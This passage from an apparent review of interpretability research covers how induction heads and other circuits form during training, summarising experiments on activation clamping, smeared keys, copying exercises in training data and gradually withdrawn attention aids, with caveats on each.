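Singh and colleagues overwrote activations at every training step while the rest of the network learned, which is a more direct intervention than a penalty. They call this clamping. Their transformer had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. Each prompt showed two images of handwritten characters with labels, followed by one of the characters again, and the model had to supply its label. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model had to find the answer in the prompt. The model first guessed between the two labels, then abruptly reached 99.99% accuracy as induction heads formed in the second layer.

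In the finished model, ablating the strongest head in the second layer lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and ablating any other head in that layer made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then retrained the network eight times, each time keeping a different second-layer head active and disabling the other seven from the start. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, though later than the full network. No particular head was therefore necessary for learning the task, and having several only made learning faster.

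Researchers can also use clamping to supply a finished part of a mechanism and test whether its absence was delaying the rest. For these tests, Singh and colleagues used a network with one active head in the second layer.

| What the clamp supplied | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token in one first-layer head | Much the same |
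| The whole contribution of the first layer | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Everything needed to find the right label | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's contribution and the copying | Almost smoothly |

They conclude that the abrupt drop comes from three parts that have to develop together: recording the previous token, matching the current character to the earlier one, and copying the label. Many earlier accounts treated copying as the easy part.

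Further training runs supported this division. When Singh and colleagues used more kinds of character, matching took longer to learn but copying didn't. When they used more labels, only copying took longer. Either change delayed the drop in the full network.

They also compared clamping with an analysis of frozen checkpoints. Copying seemed to appear abruptly when they supplied the correct attention pattern to checkpoints from an ordinary run, but the model learned it smoothly when they supplied the pattern throughout training. As in the toy model, the checkpoint analysis did not reveal that copying was delayed until the other parts developed.

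Clamping has side effects. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying. Clamping the whole first layer kept apart two kinds of information that the network would normally have to disentangle, so learning was faster partly because the task was easier. The networks were tiny and the task was artificial. An ordinary run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, which made it practical to try many clamps. Doing the same in a large language model would take much more computation.

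### Building part of the mechanism into the architecture

The altered architecture that Olsson and colleagues tested also supplies part of the induction mechanism. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. In the first layer, a token's key contains no information about the token before it, so a head can find an earlier copy of token A but can't look for the token that followed A. Olsson and colleagues changed the key at position j to a mixture:

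new keyⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

In a "smeared key", the weight σ(α) lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own value. When the weight is near 0, each position carries the key of the token before it. A query for A then matches the position after A, without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

The resulting gain in one-layer models, which have no layers to combine, is partial evidence against the suggestion that a general ability to combine layers causes both induction heads and better in-context learning. But smeared keys let any head respond to pairs of neighbouring tokens, which could also improve prediction in ways unrelated to induction.

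### Adding training data that exercises induction

Changing the training data leaves the architecture and loss function unchanged. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises into ordinary text while training models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in either the original or reverse order. The chance of inserting one before each piece of text began at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so the exercises replaced some ordinary text.

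The exercises strengthened the models' induction heads but hardly changed how well the models did a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt (few-shot performance). At 1 billion parameters, the best mixture averaged 24.3 on 14 standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for ordinary text alone. On simpler tests, such as capitalising a word or choosing the next item in a list, the model trained only on ordinary text did best. The benchmark averages may hide real differences, because several of the tests are multiple-choice and scores in the low twenties suggest that the models were close to guessing on many of them.

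Sabry and Belz then ablated the 2% of heads in each layer with the strongest induction scores. This harmed few-shot performance more than ablating random heads, with the largest relative drop in the models trained only on ordinary text. They conclude that the exercises produced more induction activity but spread it over redundant heads, so the models trained on them depended less on the strongest heads.

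The number of heads removed could explain part of this. With 12 to 24 heads per layer, 2% is less than one head, so the ablation presumably removed one head from each layer. If the exercises produced several induction heads in a layer, removing one would leave the others. Ablating every head above a fixed induction score would show whether the models depended less on induction as a whole or just less on the strongest heads.

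This experiment shows that stronger induction heads aren't enough to improve few-shot performance. It can't show whether a model needs induction heads to learn from examples in the prompt, because no condition prevented the heads from forming.

### Withdrawing an aid during training

A component may be necessary for learning and then become either permanent or dispensable, depending on how training continues. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, tested this with an aid that they could turn down gradually. They added a term to the score that decides how much position i attends to position j:

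score = (query · key)/√d + g × B(i − j)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and B is a learned table of adjustments for different distances. The gate g, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the aid. A second aid, which compared the content of tokens, had almost no effect.

The main task was associative recall, in which the prompt lists keys with their values and the model must give the value for one of the keys. The models had two layers and about 35,000 parameters. Yang and colleagues trained most of them for 3,600 steps, with five runs for each schedule, and then tested them with the aid removed.

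| Use of the aid in training | Accuracy without the aid |
|---|---|
| Always available, at a strength the model learns | 9.5% |
| Never available | 9.1% |
| Half strength until step 600, then a gradual fade to zero by step 1,050 | 73.4% |
| Half strength until step 1,050, then off | 29.3% |
| Half strength until step 600, then off | 9.7% |
| Always available for 3,600 steps, then 2,550 more without it | 17.8% |

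The model in the first row reached 77.2% with the aid, so it had come to depend on the aid. Models that never had the aid failed to learn the task. When the aid was phased out gradually, the final model performed almost as well without it as the first model did with it.

The difference comes from how quickly the aid was withdrawn, not from the amount of training. The model in the last row trained for as long without the aid as the model with the gradual fade, and for longer overall. The model whose aid was switched off at step 600 had even more time without it. Yang and colleagues reason that a small reduction in g moves the best weights only slightly, so training can keep up, whereas a sudden removal may leave the weights far from any good solution. This explains the result, but they don't test it by measuring how far the best weights move.

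Yang and colleagues also applied mean ablation to individual heads every 300 steps in three runs with the gradual fade. The most important heads differed between runs, but in all three a head first passed their threshold for necessity at step 1,200. They therefore place the onset after the end of the fade, but since the previous measurement was at step 900, the onset could have come just before the fade ended at step 1,050. The corresponding attention pattern did appear later, between steps 1,200 and 1,500.

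The result was different when the models had to estimate a linear function from examples in the prompt. When Yang and colleagues removed the aid from a model trained with it, the loss rose from 0.066 to 0.130. But a model trained without the aid reached a loss of 0.072. The first model therefore needed the aid to perform the task well, although a model could learn the task almost as well without it.

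### The four combinations

These experiments include an example of each combination of needed or not needed for running the behaviour and needed or not needed for learning it. The positional aid belongs in the table, even though it isn't a head or an MLP block, because researchers can remove it separately.

| | The final model needs it to run | The final model can run without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed for learning** | The positional aid in associative recall, if always available | The same aid, if withdrawn gradually; perhaps class-selective neurons in the early and middle layers of ResNet-50 |
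| **Not needed for learning** | The positional aid in linear regression | Any one second-layer head in Singh and colleagues' network |

"Needed for learning" applies only to the training the researchers tried. A model without the aid might have learned associative recall with ten times as many steps or a different learning rate. The ResNet-50 entry is the least certain, because the network recovered once the early penalty ended and there was no sham penalty for comparison.

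Syntactic attention in BERT probably belongs in the top row, but Chen and colleagues didn't ablate it in their finished models. They cite earlier work in which pruning specialised heads did more damage than pruning others, which suggests the left-hand column. A direct test would ablate the syntactic heads in their ordinary models at step 300,000, with random heads from the same layers as a control, and measure BLiMP accuracy again. A small drop would mean that BERT needs this kind of attention to learn grammar but not to use it. A large drop could mean either that the finished model relies on these heads for grammar or just that removing them suddenly disrupts the model.
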